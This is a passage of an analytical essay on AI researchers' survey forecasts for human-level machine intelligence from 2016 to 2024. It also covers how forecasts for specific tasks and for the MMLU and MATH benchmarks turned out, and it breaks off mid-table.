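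Readers mostly see the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2024 preprint and found seven that reported either date, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He proposes treating the HLMI and FAOL questions as two wordings of the same question and combining the answers with equal weight. With his other changes, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Respondents still disagree widely, with the middle half giving anything from 1% to 60% for 2048. He would prefer that people quote the 20% and 80% dates and leave out the median.

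## What changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys

The organisers processed the 2022 and 2023 answers in the same way, so choices such as how to fit the curves or combine the two question forms affect the comparison between the two years less than they affect any single date. The table shows the dates that Grace and colleagues give for the first three surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
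| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| People who answered on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| People who answered on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

All four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The 50% dates moved by 13 and 48 years, and the 10% dates by 2 and 13. The 10% dates had moved later between 2016 and 2022, and in 2023 they were still slightly later than in 2016. Researchers in 2023 thus gave a slightly lower chance of a very early arrival than researchers in 2016 had, and a much higher chance of arrival by the middle of the century. The chance of HLMI rose from 10% to 50% over 36 years in the 2016 forecast, compared with 20 years in the 2023 forecast.

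### Six years with almost no movement

The 2022 figure has been published as both 2059 and 2060. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 37 years until an even chance of HLMI, or 2059. Before publishing the next survey, the organisers made small changes to their code and cleaned the data more carefully, and the same answers then gave 2060. This one-year correction is small beside the 13-year fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it is as large as the whole change from 2016 to 2022, when the date moved from 2061 to 2060. That earlier change is too small to show whether researchers had changed their minds about the date.

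AI Impacts pointed out that HLMI was forecast to be 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 37 years away in the 2022 survey. Six of those eight years were only the passage of time, so the forecast date moved about two years earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, it moved 13 years earlier, although only about one year had passed.

The 13-year fall for HLMI and the 48-year fall for FAOL reflect about the same change of opinion. Using the recalculated date, HLMI was 38 years away in 2022 and 24 in 2023, which is 37% less. FAOL went from 142 years away to 93, which is 35% less. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates of 2022 gives about a one-third chance of HLMI by 2047 and about the same chance of FAOL by 2116. In 2023 both chances were a half. The average respondent had become roughly 17 percentage points more confident, and the date moved much further for FAOL because its curve is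 much flatter. The straight line is a rough approximation, and the true curves probably lie above it, in which case the change was smaller.

### Thirty-two tasks and an average shift of one year

The organisers also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a simple sorting program or composing a song good enough for the American Top 40. They used 32 of these tasks in all three surveys, with minor edits to the wording after 2016. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in under a year. They asked each person about four tasks.

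Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. This count alone is weak evidence of a shift, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine if every task were equally likely to move either way. The average task moved 1.0 years earlier. The shifts had a standard deviation of 2.0 years, so with 32 tasks the average is uncertain by about 0.35 years, though Grace and colleagues give 0.18. With either figure, the average shift was probably not zero, but it was very small compared with 13 years.

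The two results are compatible if respondents shortened the expected wait for every event by a similar proportion. The next table applies the 37% cut in the wait for HLMI to events expected at various times in the future, treating the surveys as one year apart.

| Years away in 2022 | Years away in 2023 | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.1 years earlier |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 years earlier |
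| 8 | 5.1 | 1.9 years earlier |
| 15 | 9.5 | 4.5 years earlier |
| 38 | 24 | 13 years earlier |

Under this rule, the predicted date for a task less than about 2.7 years away moves later even though respondents have become more optimistic, because the wait shrinks by less than the time between the surveys. The rule gives the average shift of one year for a task about five and a half years away. That is a plausible typical distance, since respondents in 2023 expected nearly all the tasks to be feasible within ten years.

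Some of the 11 later dates may have arisen because the organisers kept every task from 2016, including any they thought AI had already mastered. For such a task, a respondent who hadn't heard of the relevant system, or who thought it fell short of the description, might answer "two years" in any survey, so the forecast date would be a year later each year.

A uniform speed-up doesn't fit every task, though. Respondents in 2023 put the routine proof of publishable mathematical theorems 22 years away, nearly as far off as HLMI, so under the proportional rule its date should have moved about a decade earlier. But among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, the average answer hardly changed. For working out the physical laws of a virtual world, which respondents in 2023 put 12 years away, the average wait grew by 3.5 years.

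Forecasts changed most for tasks involving language. Grace and colleagues list the change in the average expected wait for each task among the people who named years. The waits for the five tasks about answering questions or writing fell by an average of 3.2 years. The largest falls were for writing a bestselling story (6.1 years) and for answering questions that have no settled answer (5.0 years). The waits for the seven tasks about playing games, from Go to poker, fell by an average of 0.8 years, less than the time between the surveys. Among occupations, the wait for machines that could replace AI researchers fell by about 22 years, while the wait for machines that could replace truck drivers didn't change.

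One would expect that pattern if researchers had been reacting to better language models. It doesn't prove that they were, because some of the language tasks may have been further away in 2022 and so had more room to move. The samples were also small. Around 250 people answered on each task in 2023, and only half of them named years.

### Chance, wording and a different set of people

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check whether the shift in answers between 2022 and 2023 could be due to chance in who replied. The test discards an equal share of the highest and lowest answers in each group before comparing the averages, so that a few answers of "never" cannot determine the result. They used a bootstrap version, which draws thousands of simulated samples from the data to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

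For FAOL, the average wait fell by 37.5 years (*p* = .0052). If researchers' views had been the same in both years, a difference that large would occur in about one comparison out of 190. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 62 years, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. For HLMI, the wait fell by 12.5 years, with an interval from 7.6 to 17.4 and a *p*-value that rounds to zero. Respondents answered in years from the survey date, so if the test used those numbers directly, a little over one year of each drop is only elapsed time, which is too little to change either conclusion.

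The changes for individual tasks are less clear. Forecasts for seven of the 32 tasks changed with a *p*-value below .05, and all seven moved earlier. Chance alone would produce one or two such changes, in either direction. The test included only respondents who named years, not those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

Readers might also worry about this difference in wording, because people asked to name years give much earlier dates. Grace and colleagues point out that even the question form that gave later dates in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022. This is a deliberately strict test, because the 2022 figure also includes the form that gives earlier dates. In calendar terms, the 2023 figure is 2057, only two or three years earlier than the 2022 date. The change in the later-date form alone must be larger, because that form gave a wait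 of more than 37 years in 2022.

The change in the sample is harder to dismiss, but adding four venues probably didn't move the dates much. Where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only venues in the 2022 survey, had very similar opinions to the full sample.

That check compares people only within 2023, so it can't show whether the NeurIPS and ICML authors who replied that year were similar to those who replied in 2022. The 11-year gap between respondents who took their first degree in Asia and the rest would explain only about 11 of the 13 years even if none of the 2022 respondents and all of the 2023 respondents had studied in Asia. The real change in the mix must have been far smaller.

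In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. If that bias was equally strong in both years, it would distort both forecast dates but have little effect on the change between them. But its strength may have differed, because AI risk was in the news far more in the months before the 2023 survey than it had been in 2022. The coverage could have drawn in more worried researchers or put off some who were tired of the subject.

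A panel, in which the same people answer twice, would remove the problem. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran one in 2019, described in *Forecasting AI progress* (2022), asking some of the 2016 survey's respondents again about high-level machine intelligence. The year in which the group's combined forecast reached 50% moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

The panel's 14-year shift, measured among the same people, was slightly larger than the 13-year shift that made news in 2023, but in a group that small it could have been due to chance. The 2023 result is more secure because hundreds of people answered in each year. The panel also suggests that researchers' forecasts may have moved later and then back between 2016 and 2022, though a result that is not statistically significant is weak evidence for that.

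### Answers that stayed the same

Researchers gave very different dates in 2023 than in 2022, but many of their other answers hardly changed. The table shows median answers to questions that appeared in both surveys. The first four ask what would happen once HLMI existed.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
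| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people at everything 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same 30 years after | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of HLMI is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar loss of human power | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that failure to control AI causes the same | not asked | 10% | 10% |

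The organisers also asked respondents about the "intelligence explosion" argument, that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up further progress in AI and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In all three surveys the median respondent thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong, even though researchers expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022.

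The stable answers about explosive progress and extinction make the comparison between surveys more believable, because they would probably have changed if the 2023 sample had contained many more enthusiasts or many more pessimists than the 2022 one. They also count against the idea that general alarm brought the forecast dates forward. Two widely signed public letters in 2023 warned of the dangers of advanced AI, but a researcher alarmed by them would have had more reason to raise their estimate of extinction risk than to change their date for HLMI.

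Medians can stay the same even when many answers change, however, because people answer such questions in round numbers. When many of them choose 5% or 10%, the median doesn't move until enough people switch from one to the other. Averages are more sensitive. The average chance respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The averages on the two questions about extinction itself barely moved, from 15.7% to 16.2% and from 20.5% to 19.4%, though only about 150 people had answered each question in 2022. Estimates of the level also differ. AI Impacts noted that Zhang and colleagues had found a median of 2% on a similar question.

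### Why two surveys cannot isolate GPT-4

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), asking experts similar questions at different times can show how they update on major events, such as the release of GPT-3. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were too far from GPT-4's release to show this, since the first closed more than seven months before it and the second opened nearly seven months after it.

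The forecast date moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second, but these two results aren't enough to determine when researchers changed their minds. They might have moved their dates by 13 years in December 2022, after trying ChatGPT, and then found GPT-4 to be about what they expected. They might have been unmoved by ChatGPT and changed their forecasts in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Or they might have moved their dates a little every month, as papers that the public never heard of came out.

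The large changes in forecasts for writing and question answering suggest that language models caused the shift, and the steady median estimates of extinction risk make public alarm a less likely cause. But we can't tell from the answers which models were responsible, because ChatGPT, GPT-4, and their rivals from Google and Anthropic were all language models.

The spring 2022 releases are an easier case, because PaLM, Chinchilla and DALL-E 2 were all public before the 2022 survey opened in June. Metaculus users had moved their dates many years earlier that spring, while the surveyed researchers still gave 2060. Either the researchers were less impressed by these systems or they took longer to take them into account. If they took longer, some of the change in the 2023 survey was a response to work that predates ChatGPT.

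A different design could have given better evidence of why forecasts changed. The organisers could have sent invitations in random batches throughout the year, so that people answering the week before a release differed only by chance from those answering the week after. They could have surveyed the same people at each stage, as Zhang and colleagues did, but with a larger group. They could also have asked respondents what had changed their minds, although people are not always good judges of that. Any of these would have had to start before GPT-4's release, and nobody outside OpenAI knew the date far in advance.

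### The survey of December 2024

The organisers ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, but the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They got 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake.

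| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Years away | 45 | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Years away | 122 | 142 | 93 | 74 |

This survey took place about fourteen months after the previous one, the same interval as between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but GPT-4 was already public when the interval began. The HLMI date still moved five years earlier and the wait shrank by 25%, compared with 13 years and 37% in the earlier interval, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If researchers' forecasts would have moved five years in that interval without those two releases, about eight of the 13 years would be due to whatever was special about 2022 and 2023. If the nearly flat stretch from 2016 to 2022 is the better baseline, almost all 13 would be. The choice of baseline matters more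 than any refinement of the survey's arithmetic, and the survey data aren't enough to determine which is right.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL also shrank, from 69 years to 56. Portfolio reports that the organisers still could not fully explain the gap.

On the general question about future AI advances, the median estimate of extinction risk did not change in 2023 but rose from 5% to 10% in 2024, while the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. This pattern is typical when answers cluster on round numbers, so the average is the better guide to how much opinion changed. Researchers' preferences about the speed of AI progress changed less. In 2024, 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, compared with 35% in 2023, although the share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%.

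The sample may also be changing. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies have been publishing less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. If this continues, later surveys will sample a different mix of researchers even though the organisers recruit them in the same way. It is unknown whether the missing researchers would give earlier or later dates, since the survey can't reach people who don't publish.

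The 2042 date also reflects what researchers thought 21 months before it was published. The HLMI date had fallen by 13 years in less time than that.

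## How researchers' forecasts of single tasks turned out

Nobody can yet check the researchers' date for HLMI. But the survey organisers also asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, and some of those dates had passed by early 2023. The 2016 respondents' forecasts were fairly accurate, but the 2022 respondents predicted that several tasks were years away when AI systems could already do them or would do them within months.

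### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the forecasts of all 32 tasks for Rethink Priorities, a research group. He used the answers of respondents who had estimated the number of years until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each task, and took the median for each probability. For writing a good high school history essay, the medians were 2, 7 and 15 years.

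In the survey, a task was "feasible" if a leading lab that chose to do it could manage it within a year. Outsiders can't observe this, so Levermore looked for public demonstrations and allowed labs a year to produce them. He compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, with the chances respondents had given of each task becoming feasible within five and a half years.

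He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and was 90% sure that the true number was between 7 and 15. The forecasts implied that AI would have done about nine.

| Chance given for the first 5.5 years | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

A Brier score averages the squared gaps between the forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Levermore rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, and counted anything lower as 10%. That puts 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%:

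(6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²) ÷ 32 = 0.21.

About 70% of the total comes from the six tasks that AI did despite a forecast of 10%. Four of the six involve language or code: writing simple Python, two kinds of question answering, and explaining a program's moves in a computer game.

Levermore concluded that the respondents had forecast fairly well. He calculated that they would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. He also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, which gave a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that respondents knew which areas would progress fastest.

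However, that shuffle was unlucky. The same forecasts would score about 0.27 on average across all possible shuffles. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI turned out to have done, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that share in 2016, but the comparison suggests that respondents did well mainly by judging the overall pace correctly, and less by knowing which tasks AI would do first.

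### How much depends on the judge

Levermore warned that some of his judgements were subjective. His first version gave a score of 0.19. After readers commented, he changed his mind about two tasks and revised the score to 0.21.

One of the two was beating the best human players at StarCraft II, a strategy game. He had counted this as done, but then decided that DeepMind had not shown that its program could reliably beat the very best. This didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the total either way. The score changed only because he now counted the other task, explaining a program's moves, as done. ChatGPT had explained its moves to him in a game of Scrabble, and had clearly described what it imagined another program was doing in *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is weak evidence that its explanations were correct, but the survey requires only an explanation that "feels concise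 and complete to a layman".

The next table shows what other changes to his final judgements would do.

| Change | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Count StarCraft II as done | 0.21 |
| Count explaining moves as not done | 0.19 |
| Count simple Python code as not done | 0.19 |
| Count the history essay as done | 0.24 |

The Python and essay tasks were both in dispute. Commenting on the forum copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the survey's organisers in 2022, objected to counting language models as having done the sorting tasks. In the Python task, the system receives only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort, a standard sorting method, at work, but a model such as OpenAI's Codex has seen many quicksort programs in training. Levermore replied that the limit applies to what the system receives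 when it does the task, not to its training. If Stein-Perlman is right, the 2016 respondents look more accurate, because they had thought it unlikely that AI would manage this so soon.

### The same tasks six years later

Alexander reached a similar conclusion about the 2016 survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. He counted six tasks for which respondents' forecasts were too early and six for which they were too late. Only one outcome contradicted a forecast they were 90% sure of, that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

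He then looked at the 2022 survey, which had the same questions and a similar response rate, though only 45 of its about 740 respondents had also taken part in 2016. Writing in 2023, he judged that AI had already done nine of the tasks, all sooner than the 2022 median forecast. He says respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so early.

The earliest of the 2022 median dates was 2024, so in 2023 Alexander could find forecasts that were too late but none that were too early. His one-sided count is therefore weaker evidence of a bias toward late dates than it seems. The eight tasks that arrived before the dates by which respondents gave them a 10% chance are better evidence, because well-calibrated forecasts would have produced at most about three among the 32 tasks. These weren't eight separate mistakes, though. Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT alone with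 five new tasks, and respondents had not foreseen one system that could do many things.

Three tasks show how the forecasts went wrong. The 2016 and 2022 dates are the medians Alexander used. The change in the average wait comes from Grace and colleagues and covers only respondents who named years.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Fall in average wait, 2022 to 2023 | Done, according to Alexander |
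|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2.5 years | 2021 |
| Write a good history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 1.2 years | 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 1.0 years | 2019 |

**Python.** The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a program such as quicksort in 2026. Alexander judged that it did so in 2021. In 2022, the median respondent still thought this was three years away, and the survey's combined forecast was about 2027. In October 2023 the combined forecast was about 2025, although GPT-4 had been writing much longer programs for months. One person who took the survey has suggested that the question's full wording sets a higher bar than "simple Python code" implies.

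The essay task requires AI to write an essay that would earn high grades in a high school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. The 2016 survey's median forecast of 2023 looks almost perfect by Alexander's judgment. Levermore, writing in February 2023, disagreed because a teacher had marked two of ChatGPT's history essays below average, and he thought somebody would have reported a fully generated essay that got high marks. After a reader pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Levermore agreed that it probably passed, but it had come out too late for his cut-off. On either view, the 2022 respondents should have expected the essay within a year, but their median forecast was three years. In the October 2023 survey, the median date was still about 2025.

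**Poker.** In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series champion, at Texas hold 'em. All three of Alexander's judges agreed that this met the description. The 2016 respondents had forecast 2019. The 2022 respondents still forecast that the task was five years away, and the 2023 respondents gave nearly the same date.

### Explanations for the errors of 2022

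Respondents may have found questions about tasks that AI had already done so odd that they assumed they had misunderstood them. Alexander tested this idea with the five tasks that ChatGPT was the first to do, which no AI had done when the survey closed in August 2022. Respondents had put them 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years away, but ChatGPT came out within four months of the survey closing, so odd questions can't explain those errors.

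Another explanation is that respondents didn't know the newest systems. They could not have tried ChatGPT in the summer of 2022, and the organisers assigned tasks at random, so a specialist in robot arms might have had to forecast when AI would win at poker. The 2023 survey allows a partial test, because by then anyone could use ChatGPT. The average forecast of the wait for good answers to questions with no settled answer fell by five years, as one would expect if respondents had learnt what the systems could do. The forecast for the essay fell by little more than the time between the surveys. Unfamiliarity therefore explains some of the errors but probably not all.

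Alexander's explanation is that people without a worked-out view pick a number of years away that sounds reasonable. He compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. If "hard but not impossible" sounds like six years, respondents will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If AI does the task in 2023, the 2016 respondents will look wise and the 2022 respondents foolish. If respondents had kept giving the same number of years, every date would have moved six years later between the surveys. The median task's date moved three years later, halfway between that and no change.

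The surveys counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year by trying, even if none had tried. Commenters on Levermore's post thought Angry Birds remained unbeaten mainly because no lab had seriously tried. He guessed there was a 40% to 50% chance that leading labs, had they tried a year earlier, would by then have done two of four unfinished tasks: Angry Birds, laundry, a set of Atari games and learning Go from few games. The 2016 respondents, who expected several of these early, may therefore have been closer to the truth than a search for public demonstrations suggests. The same definition makes the 2022 respondents look less accurate. If ChatGPT did a task in November 2022, a lab was less than a year from doing it when they answered, so the task was already feasible and the right answer was zero years.

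### From single tasks to a date for HLMI

Levermore cautioned that people who forecast well over a few years may not do so over decades, and he knew of no evidence either way. The long-range task forecasts give some reason for doubt. HLMI covers every task, so AI should not master any single task after it. Yet in 2016, among respondents who named years, the median forecast was 40 years for HLMI (2056) and 50 years for routinely proving publishable mathematical theorems (2066).

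By 2022 the forecast date for theorems had moved to 2037. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition had moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for writing a bestseller from 2046 to 2032. In 2016 these three tasks had the longest forecast waits of the 32, about as long as the wait for HLMI. The combined HLMI forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. Forecasts for near-term tasks mostly moved later. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. Researchers do not seem to have based their HLMI forecasts on their forecasts for single tasks.

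The errors also don't clearly show whether forecasts of HLMI are too early or too late. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding but slower in games and robotics. HLMI depends on the last task that machines learn to do, so researchers could be far too pessimistic about essays and still too optimistic about HLMI. Short-term forecasts don't show how errors grow over longer periods either. The 2022 respondents put HLMI 38 years away. If they overestimated every wait by five years, the corrected forecast is 33 years, but if they predicted twice the actual wait each time, it is 19 years.

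Alexander still thought such forecasts better than nothing. In the 2022 survey, the order in which respondents expected AI to do the tasks correlated weakly but positively (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order. He warned against using known errors to justify moving the date in whichever direction one already favoured.

The 2016 answers that Levermore left out could provide a further test. These respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the first deadline, ten years after the survey, had not yet passed when Levermore scored the forecasts. It passed in 2026. For a song good enough for the American Top 40, people who named years put the 50% point ten years away, while people who gave probabilities put the chance by then at 27.5%. In ten tasks that Levermore sampled, asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. Scoring both sets would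 help to show which form of question produces better forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the form of question changed the HLMI forecast by 17 years.

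## Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022 against GPT-4's scores

Benchmark scores depend less on the marker's judgement than grades for a history essay do, because each question has one right answer, and developers publish their results. In 2021 and 2022, several groups forecast the highest scores that AI systems would reach on the MMLU and MATH benchmarks by given dates. GPT-4 set the record on MMLU in March 2023, and a specially trained version of it set the record on MATH later that spring.

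### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants forecast the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt had helped create two of them, MMLU and MATH. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing in short videos. The fourth, a version of CIFAR-10, tests whether a system still classifies small pictures correctly after someone has altered them to fool it.

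Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with larger payouts for the later years. Hypermind used a scoring rule under which people earn most, on average, by entering the probabilities they believe. Between 60 and 70 people took part, earning an average of about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast.

The best published scores at the time were 6.9% on MATH and about 50% on MMLU.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Record in June 2022 |
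|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters came within four points on both vision benchmarks. They underestimated MMLU by ten points and MATH by 38. Both results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90% likely to contain them. If the four benchmarks were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more such ranges about one time in twenty. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the forecasters had thought any score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely.

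The forecast for MATH missed by so much because Google happened to publish its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high. The forecasters' mistake was giving almost no chance to a sudden jump, rather than misjudging a steady rate of progress.

They had also forecast 21% on MATH for June 2023, 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. In 2021 Steinhardt thought these forecasts surprisingly high, and found it "wild" that they seemed to imply 80% by about 2028. The record score reached roughly the 2025 figure three years early. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the record at the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

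### Why the forecasters of 2021 were so far off

Hypermind's interface was partly to blame. It capped the standard deviation of each forecast, which limited how widely a person could spread their probability, and it did not let forecasters combine several curves as Metaculus does. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record who entered the contest, complained that the caps were arbitrary, varied from question to question, and made his forecasts and the crowd's too narrow.

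After the results came in, Lifland estimated how much Hypermind's cap on the width of forecasts had contributed to his misses. He thought there was about a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the interface had been less restrictive. On MATH, he had not used all the width allowed. A mixture of curves would have let him put more weight on high scores, but he was about 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

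A second forecast supports him. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team, around $2,500 to forecast the MATH record in 2026, using software that allowed a forecast curve of any shape. Even with better pay and a better interface, the team gave only about a one-in-four chance that the record would exceed 50.3% by 2026. Minerva reached that score in 2022.

Forecasters had very little evidence about MATH. Developers had tried only a few models on it, and all of them scored in single digits. Minerva passed 40% with fewer than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, instead of the 10<sup>35</sup> that the early trend had implied, because Google changed the method as well as the size. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), Steinhardt went through the sources of the gain:

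- Google gave an existing model, PaLM, extra training on scientific papers and web pages, and kept the mathematical notation that earlier data collectors had usually thrown away.
- The model wrote out its reasoning before answering.
- It solved each problem many times and gave the most common answer. There are many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right, so the right answer tends to win the vote. Voting added almost 17 points.
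- Increasing the model from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters added about 7 points.

Even the 62-billion-parameter version, about a third of GPT-3's size, scored about 43% with voting. The new algorithms that MATH's creators had thought necessary arrived within about a year, which neither they nor the forecasters had foreseen.

The forecasters could have seen from other benchmarks that scores can rise quickly. One reader of Steinhardt's results recalled that the record on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought that, with so few results to go on, even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted to having the benefit of hindsight.

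Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Based on that record, someone entering the Hypermind contest a month later had no reason to think that AI forecasts should be higher.

AI researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the Hypermind crowd did, and he thought most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were far too hard for any model. But no researchers had registered forecasts that anyone could score, so this judgment rests on Steinhardt's impression of his colleagues.

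### How to read a percentile

On 17 July 2022, about two weeks after the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for 30 June 2023. He and his students had spent an hour listing considerations, looking up facts and comparing their estimates.

| Percentile | MATH | | Percentile | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 55% | | 18th | 74% |
| 33rd | 66% | | 25th | 77% |
| 50th | 73% | | 50th | 82% |
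| 80th | 84% | | 75th | 89% |
| 90th | 90% | | | |

Steinhardt's 80th percentile for MATH was 84%, meaning he saw an 80% chance that the record would be lower than 84%.

The MMLU record on 30 June 2023 was GPT-4's 86.4%, which is 63% of the way from the 50th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast (82%) to the 75th (89%). That puts it at about the 66th percentile, so he had given a score at least that high about a 34% chance. The MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly faster progress on MATH.

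Neither result is surprising. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's results are spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles of the forecasts, with a tenth of them above the 90th. Forecasts are too wide if the results land near the 50th percentile every time, and too low or too narrow if the results keep landing above the 95th, as MATH and MMLU both did in 2022. Two results are too few to show that a forecaster is well calibrated, but they can show that one is badly wrong.

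### How Steinhardt reached his numbers

He tried several ways of forecasting the MATH score. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark came out, a pace that would reach 85% by June 2023. But scores on other benchmarks had usually risen quickly at first and then more slowly, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%.

He also added up the gains available from existing methods. Replacing voting with a better way to choose among a model's answers might add eight points, further training on mathematics about five, and clearer written reasoning three to five. He expected a gain of about 21 points if a large lab tried, which again gave 71%. He gave a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. After settling on 71%, he saw that the Metaculus median was 74% and raised his forecast to 73%.

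For MMLU he started from two models that were good at different things. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, out of 57, it averaged 54.9% against Minerva's 75.0%. A model as good as the better of the two in every subject would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

which gives 74.2%. He thought there was about a 65% chance that a lab would build such a model within the year. The record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and he assumed that this would slow to three-quarters of the pace, for another 10.8 points. The total is 85%. Adding only the improvements that he thought easy to make to 74.2% gave about 79%. He settled on 83%, then lowered it to 82% because he saw an 18% chance that nobody would publish a major new model that year.

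Hypermind's crowd forecast for MMLU was 72.5% at the time. Steinhardt thought this was too low because a lab could score higher by combining the strengths of two existing models.

### Who came closest

Metaculus copied the Hypermind questions for June 2023 onward. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* excludes models trained specifically on MMLU data and counts only scores that developers have published. Hypermind's second round closed on 14 August 2022, so its users had four more weeks than Steinhardt and could read his reasoning.

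The XPT collected forecasts over roughly the same months, but for June 2024 instead of June 2023. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that these groups gave to the scores AI systems actually achieved, and the table uses those figures. They are presumably the probabilities of scores at least that high.

| Forecasters | Deadline | MATH median | Chance given to the MATH result or higher | MMLU median | Chance given to the MMLU result or higher |
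|---|---|---|---|---|---|
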